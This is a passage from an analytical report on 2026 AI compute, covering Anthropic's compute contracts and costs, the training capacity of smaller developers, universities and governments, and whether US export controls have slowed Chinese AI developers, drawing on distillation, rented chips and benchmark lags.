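With the same staff as the leader but a tenth of its research compute, a developer would progress at about 35% of the leader's pace, and with a hundredth, at about 13%. The formula's exponents are rough guesses, and it leaves out what a developer can learn from other people's papers and from staff it hires away, which may matter more to a small company than its own experiments. A developer that copies others would therefore probably progress faster than these estimates, while one that wants to be first would probably be closer to them.

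### How the largest developers secure supply

Spare capacity was scarce in 2026, so a developer that had underestimated its needs paid heavily for more. Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute on short-term commitments in the third quarter, about half of its compute spending, according to Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026). Anthropic says this compute "currently costs significantly more" than what it gets under multi-year deals. Its lease of SpaceX's Colossus 1 site, at $1.25 billion a month, would account for $3.75 billion of the $5 billion if Anthropic counts it as short-term.

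| Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.8 billion |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 48% | 58% |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic blames its loss mainly on short-term compute. But without the $2 billion donation charge, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion, so the rise in compute costs from 48% to 58% of revenue is a better measure of the problem than the loss. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue growth by about $600 million.

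Long contracts are the main way to avoid this. By November, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The commitments had grown quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted roughly $800 billion in the first version of the prospectus, a week earlier, and expected the company to need more.

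At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending, $895 billion would pay for 23 years of compute. Some of the contracts last 20 years, but others last only one, so Anthropic is counting on its revenue growing several times over. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about a sixth of what it has promised to pay. Anthropic would still owe the money if demand slowed, and Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers can leave at any time.

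Anthropic has deals with several suppliers. An Anthropic announcement carried by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, lists up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and 5 gigawatts of Google's TPUs through Google and Broadcom. Together these are about seven times the capacity Anthropic was thought to have at the end of 2025. Its agreements with SpaceX are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

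A developer that can use chips from different designers has more sources of supply. Anthropic has spent years on software that assigns work to Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs. Amazon and Google can offer their own chips without paying Nvidia's large profit margin, so some of the saving may reach Anthropic. A small developer could rent the same chips but would have to spread the cost of adapting its software over far fewer of them. OpenAI is going further with its own chip, Jalapeño.

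Anthropic relies on cloud computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have all invested in it and buy its models but also compete with it. According to the prospectus, they could put their own needs first when compute is short, or learn about Anthropic's plans from what it orders. Anthropic has therefore begun leasing dedicated capacity from partners that find the land and power and manage the data centres. Forlini reports that rent under these leases comes to $125.2 billion over five years, and that Broadcom may provide $42 billion of financing.

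OpenAI is expanding on a similar scale. It expects its capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to more than 10 in 2027, according to Epoch AI. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division need such contracts less, because their parent companies own the chips and can pay for them with advertising profits.

### What everyone else can train, fine-tune or run

The next table shows how long a 10²⁶ run would take four groups outside China if each used all the chips in its example only for that run. The smaller developer and the university are hypothetical.

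| Group | Chips in the example | Time for a 10²⁶ run | Largest realistic training project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US developer | Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025 | 2.5 days | Frontier models, several at a time |
| Smaller developer | 20,000 rented H100s | 21 weeks | A general model of a few times 10²⁵ operations |
| University group | 64 rented H100s | 125 years | A model with a few billion parameters |
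| Government | India's 38,000 subsidised chips | 11 weeks, if they formed one cluster | A national or specialised model |

A smaller developer, such as Mistral in France, could probably pay for one run of 10²⁶ operations, but it would have more trouble paying for the experiments that make the run worth doing. At the March price, renting 20,000 H100s for a year cost $412 million, with about $100 million due in advance. If the company used a tenth of that time for its final run, it would have 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems to have taken, judging by its price. With 2026 methods, the new model should be much better than Sonnet was, but probably well behind the leading developers' newest models.

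That can still be a good business, because some customers want a model that is especially good in their language or industry, or one they can run on their own premises. Smaller developers can also avoid most of the training cost by starting from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

Universities depend on such models. In a month, 64 H100s do about 7 × 10²² operations, enough to train a model with 3 billion parameters on 3.7 trillion tokens. Researchers can use a model that size to study how training works, but not to learn how a frontier model behaves.

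Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new data, is much cheaper. Adjusting all the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, which is about 300 H100-hours of work. That costs about $800 at the October price. Most research groups could afford it even if the work were several times less efficient.

For larger models, memory is the problem. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips have to store corrections and running averages as well as the parameters. At that rate, 64 H100s could fine-tune a model of about 300 billion parameters, and a model with a trillion would need at least 200. The group could still train a small set of added parameters and leave the rest unchanged, which takes far less memory but may teach the model less.

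Running the trillion-parameter model requires only its parameters. Stored at 4 bits each, they take up 500 gigabytes, so they fit on one server with eight H100s, which would rent for about $17,000 a month at late-November prices. A university could therefore run a model that it could never train and could only partly fine-tune. It can't run closed models itself, because their developers keep the parameters secret and sell access over the internet.

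Resources vary most among governments. The 100,000 chips in a single planned European gigafactory could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 12 days if they were GB300s. India's chips are spread among several companies and many users, so they are better suited to a large number of small projects. $190 million is a modest sum for a national budget.

A government that wanted to keep up with the leading developers would need a much larger budget. The European Union plans a €20 billion fund for its gigafactories, and Anthropic now spends that much on compute in well under a year. The government would also have to hire researchers, pay for years of experiments and replace its chips every few years, probably without the user revenue that covers much of this spending at Anthropic. Few governments have tried so far. Poleg reports in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the United States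 and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models in Epoch AI's database. The database omits models with no estimate of training compute, but a government project large enough to change that share noticeably would be hard to miss.

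## Have export controls held back Chinese AI developers?

American export controls have left Chinese developers with less compute and have probably delayed the best Chinese models by a few months. It is harder to tell whether the controls have also reduced the number of people using those models, because Chinese developers have less money as well as fewer chips than their American rivals. In early December 2026, the leading Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public American model on general tests. Some estimates of the gap in particular skills were twice as long.

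### What would have happened without controls

Chip counts show whether Chinese developers are short of compute, test scores show whether their models lag, and revenue, prices or rationing show whether they have lost users. Judging the effect of export controls requires comparing all of these with what would have happened without the controls, which nobody can observe.

Without export controls, Chinese companies would have had roughly 25% to 45% more total compute at the end of 2025. This is a rough guess based on Nvidia's earlier sales. China provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's article for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). If Chinese companies had kept that share of the 13 million H100e that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, they would have had 2.6 to 3.3 million. ChinaTalk estimates that they had about 1.9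 million H100e of foreign chips, including smuggled and rented ones, which is 0.7 to 1.3 million fewer.

Judging the effect of export controls by China's share of Nvidia's sales could overstate or understate it. American companies have raised their spending so fast that China's share would probably have fallen anyway. But without controls, Huawei could have kept ordering processors from TSMC. There is little doubt that China has a chip shortage, since Chinese buyers have paid large premiums for smuggled chips. Beijing's import limits have made the shortage worse since 2025.

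Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. There is no earlier record to compare this with, since the first broad controls came in October 2022, less than two months before ChatGPT. The controls also took effect gradually, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and could buy Nvidia's modified versions for another year.

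### How far behind Chinese models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best closed model as of 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

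The measured lag depends a lot on the date used. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Customers could already use the model through Moonshot's own service on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and counting from then gives 52 days. After a release, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. If none does, it will reach six months at the start of March 2027.

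In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI's Barry found that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored about as well on cybersecurity as closed models had six to seven months earlier. This lag is longer than Raschka's figure, partly because Barry's finding came out on 16 October, a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro was released.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested Kimi's hacking ability on simulated company networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi did about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three of these networks. That put Kimi four months behind at its launch, or five when its weights were released, compared with about two months on Raschka's general measure. So Kimi does seem to be further behind at hacking than at most other things.

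That isn't true of every Chinese model. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the earlier GLM-5.2 and found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. By these tests, GLM-5.2 was two months closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall.

The choice of test questions affects the measured gap at least as much as the choice of skill. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model for public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer figure is probably closer to what users would notice on unfamiliar work. Epoch AI's test of whether models can follow furniture assembly, listed in its *Open-weight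 models*, gave a gap of about seven months.

Three months is therefore a fair estimate of Kimi's lag on general public tests in early December, but it is near the low end of the plausible range. A lag can also stay the same in months while the difference in ability grows. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, which corresponded to about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If American developers improve their models faster, a four-month lag will mean a larger difference. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on Epoch AI's index than the earlier trend predicted, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

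All these comparisons use models that the public can try. As Raschka points out, American developers may have reached Kimi's score earlier with private models. The lag between releases understates the lag in what companies can build only if American developers hold their models back for longer than Chinese developers do. For example, if Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 four months before releasing it, and Moonshot released Kimi one month after finishing it, the real lag would be three months longer than the public one. A company worried about misuse is likely to hold its models back for longer, but nobody outside the companies can measure these delays.

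### Why the delay is shorter than the compute gap suggests

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax, did together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a developer with *G* times less compute should reach the leader's present level after about

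$$12 \times \frac{\ln G}{\ln 6} \text{ months}$$

By this calculation, a tenfold gap would produce a lag of 15 months. The measured lags are mostly between two and ten months, so something must be offsetting much of the gap.

Chinese developers cope with the controls partly by designing more efficient models. A model normally keeps a record of all the earlier text in a conversation, and this record takes up scarce high-bandwidth memory. DeepSeek's "latent attention" compresses the record. In part of Moonshot's Kimi K3, a form of linear attention replaces the growing record with a fixed-size summary. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that Moonshot credits K3's improvement mainly to such changes in architecture.

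Scarcity may even encourage efficiency research, because a developer with little compute has more reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it. But Epoch AI doubts that Chinese developers innovate faster than American ones overall. American companies have far more compute for experiments, and they can also read DeepSeek's papers.

Developers also benefit from knowing that an approach works. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's version, R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. OpenAI's o1 took perhaps ten times as many, although that figure is little more than a guess.

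The largest saving probably comes from training on other models' outputs, which the industry loosely calls distillation. A developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer then doesn't have to use a lot of computation training its model to find good solutions by trial and error.

Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on answers from its model Claude. Training on another model's answers takes little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to pass on much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 to another model, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

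Training a model on a stronger model's answers has limits. On a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on its answers scored 72.6%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored 28.9%. Developers still need their own large-scale reinforcement learning to do well on long tasks. They also can't copy a model that its owner keeps private.

Epoch AI tentatively thinks distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If distillation shrank a tenfold compute gap to between 2-fold and 3.3-fold, the formula above would give a lag of five to eight months, which is close to most of the measurements.

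In 2026, American developers strengthened their defences against distillation, which tested how much Chinese progress depends on it. For more than two months, Chinese companies released only smaller, cheaper models, and some commentators took this as proof that Chinese progress had been copying all along. 佘 considers K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October despite the defences, the clearest counterexample. The model is good evidence that Chinese developers can do more than copy. It is weaker evidence of how much copying helps, because Moonshot could have collected its data before the defences improved.

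Rented chips have offset the controls more directly. They make up about 36% of the compute that Chinese companies use. By the same formula, losing all of them would add about three months to the lag. The formula also gives a rough estimate of how far the controls had set Chinese developers back by the end of 2025. With 25% to 45% more compute, they would have been about one and a half to two and a half months closer to the frontier. This estimate treats the country's chips as one pool and assumes that training would have received its usual share, so the real effect could easily be twice as large or close to nothing.

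### What Chinese developers report

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas chips, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Releasing models less often would increase a developer's average lag even if each new model were no further behind at release. Suppose each model is two months behind when it comes out. With a release every six months, the lag grows from two months to eight before the next release and averages five. With a release every year, it grows from two months to 14 and averages eight. Other Chinese developers would fill some of the gaps between releases with their own models.

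This is good evidence that Moonshot relies heavily on rented chips, but it isn't yet evidence of a delay. The forecast assumes a complete loss of access, but the November rule lets American officials grant licences case by case and exempts smaller rentals. The sources are also anonymous, and a company that wants those licences has a reason to describe the damage as severe.

Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. It instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs like a model three or four times as large. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on better defences against distillation and said the November chip rule could push the launch of GLM-5.5 into 2027. The rule had been in force for only a week when the newspaper's report came out, so it can explain little of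 the delay so far.

McGuire writes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called compute its biggest constraint, most recently in the technical paper for its V3.2 model in December 2025. DeepSeek has no obvious reason to invent this in a paper written for other researchers. Still, its next generation, V4, did not fall unusually far behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a typical lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

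Huawei's hardware seems to matter more for running DeepSeek's models than for training them, judging by DeepSeek's plans for its Ulanqab cluster. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, although its rated speed is nearly 80% as high. At 60%, the 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would match about 260,000 H100s, rather than the 330,000 their rated speed implies. This evidence doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used to train V4.

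Some evidence suggests that the shortage also limits how many customers Chinese companies can serve. Alibaba, for example, expects export controls and uncertain supply to hold back its cloud business in 2027, which would mean less revenue and fewer users.

Prices are harder to interpret. At launch, Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot might have set that price because it was short of chips and needed to limit demand, or because the model is good.

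Open weights also make the effect of export controls harder to judge, because anyone with American chips can run a Chinese model. Several of the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, are Chinese, though its figures exaggerate the Chinese share because most people who use Claude don't go through it. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI finds that China's open-weight developers give priority to efficient models that others can easily adapt and deploy. Publishing the weights is a sensible way for a company to gain users it can't serve itself, but it earns little from them. Controls could therefore reduce Chinese developers' revenue much more than the use of their models.

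### The case for tight controls

McGuire argues that selling chips to China would give away the one large American advantage, computing hardware, because China already matches or exceeds the United States in data, research talent, algorithms and electricity. Huawei can't make enough chips to replace the American ones. In December 2025 McGuire calculated that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026, they would provide only about 4% as much compute as Nvidia's. Epoch AI later estimated almost the same ratio.

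McGuire also warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That would be enough chips for four companies to each have a data centre with 750,000 of them. By comparison, Huawei's site at Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

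Sales on that scale never happened, mostly because Beijing restricted them. Beijing kept limiting imports even after Washington approved the H200, so it seems to want a domestic market for Chinese chips more than McGuire assumed. He had called China's earlier refusal of H20s "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips.

*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, makes a similar case about the B30A, which Nvidia planned for China as half of a B300 at half the price. A buyer could connect twice as many, and IFP estimates that a training cluster would cost only about 20% more than one built from B300s. President Trump declined to allow sales of the B30A.

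IFP assumed that in 2026 American companies would make chips equivalent to 6.89 million B300s and Chinese companies would make the equivalent of 167,000. It also assumed that the United States would get three-quarters of the American chips that didn't go to China. The table shows the calculation with total supply fixed.

| Case | New US compute (million B300s) | New Chinese compute (million B300s) | US lead |
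|---|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 5.17 | 0.17 | 31× |
| 4% of American chips smuggled | 4.96 | 0.44 | 11× |
| 16% of American chips sold to China | 4.34 | 1.27 | 3.4× |

In IFP's most extreme case, China would come out slightly ahead if every American chip company could sell to it without restriction, but Beijing's policy makes this unrealistic. The second row is the most informative. China's own production is so small that a leak of 4% removes nearly two-thirds of the American lead, so strict rules on sales achieve much less without good enforcement. The table leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which provide more compute than smuggling does.

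It is also unclear how much a lead of a few months is worth. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, but in an Epoch AI test it still turned security fixes for six versions of Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. Export controls didn't keep that ability out of China, or away from anyone else who downloads the model. AISI describes the gap as advance notice of what will soon be available without a closed developer's safeguards. That notice is useful if software companies and governments use it to prepare.

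### The case against

Nvidia and other critics object that export controls cost American companies sales, give Huawei a protected market, and lose the United States the influence that comes from China's dependence on American technology.

The sales were large, at almost $18 billion for the H20 alone. But Nvidia couldn't meet demand for much of 2026, so a chip that didn't go to China usually went to another buyer at a similar price. IFP used the same reasoning to argue that exports could leave American customers with fewer chips. This reasoning gets weaker as supply improves. If the unsold servers that appeared in November are the start of a surplus, each sale that the rules block will be a real loss.

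The argument that export controls have helped Huawei is harder to dismiss. Huawei's AI chip revenue has grown very quickly, and Chinese chips account for a rising share of purchasing budgets. IFP replies that Huawei already sells nearly everything it can make, and that shortages of memory and manufacturing equipment limit its output, so competition from Nvidia would hardly have reduced that output in 2026. IFP also correctly expected the Chinese government to create demand for Chinese chips regardless of US policy.

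This reply is convincing for the next year or two but less so after that. High prices today pay for research and factories that will matter in 2030. Each developer that adapts its code to Huawei's chips also makes Huawei's software better for the next developer.

However, Huawei's production is limited mainly by the restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory, and the United States could keep those while selling finished chips. That would be the most consistent policy for someone who worries more about Chinese chipmakers than about Chinese models. IFP and McGuire worry at least as much about the models, so they want to restrict finished chips too.

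A supplier has influence only while the customer keeps buying. IFP predicted in October 2025 that Beijing's limits on Nvidia chips would be short-lived or would shrink, provided that Beijing didn't want to fall further behind. A year later the limits were still in place. That counts against IFP's prediction, but also against Nvidia's argument that sales would make China dependent on American chips, because sales can't do that if the Chinese government won't let the chips in. Critics of the controls can answer that Beijing learned from them not to rely on American suppliers. This is plausible, since Washington restricted one Nvidia chip after another once Chinese companies had started buying them. But self-sufficiency in chips was already a stated Chinese goal, and lifting the controls now probably wouldn't restore trust.

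### Controls or money?

American cloud companies were investing about seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones when McGuire wrote, and Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine to one by 2027. McGuire argues that this is mainly because Chinese companies can't get the chips to fill more data centres. The large orders that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent placed for weaker graphics cards partly support this, since they suggest that the companies have money they would rather spend on better hardware.

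Export controls are a weaker explanation for the tenfold gap between Anthropic and start-ups such as Z.ai and MiniMax. Until November 2026 these start-ups could generally rent Nvidia's newest chips in Malaysia without breaking American rules. With Anthropic's budget, they could have rented far more, although finding that much capacity would have been difficult. Much of the gap therefore reflects their lack of revenue and investors.

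Amazon faces no export controls and is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, yet Raschka found that its open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier in December, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi. Amazon may have cared more about making Ergo cheap to run than about its test scores. Still, Ergo's lag is a reason not to attribute all of Kimi's lag to the controls.

A shortage of chips and a lack of investment also reinforce each other. With fewer chips, a developer serves fewer customers, earns less and has less to invest in its next model. According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the long-term position of open models depends more on economics than on ability. Export controls could do lasting damage through lost revenue even if they had little direct effect on any single model, and that damage would look just like a lack of investment.

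The November rule could help to separate the effects of chip supply and money, because it threatens the supply of rented chips without directly changing how much money developers have. If officials refuse most licences, companies that depend on overseas chips should fall behind Chinese rivals that own theirs. But American developers tightened their defences against distillation only a few months earlier, so slow progress at Moonshot or Z.ai in 2027 would have at least two possible causes.
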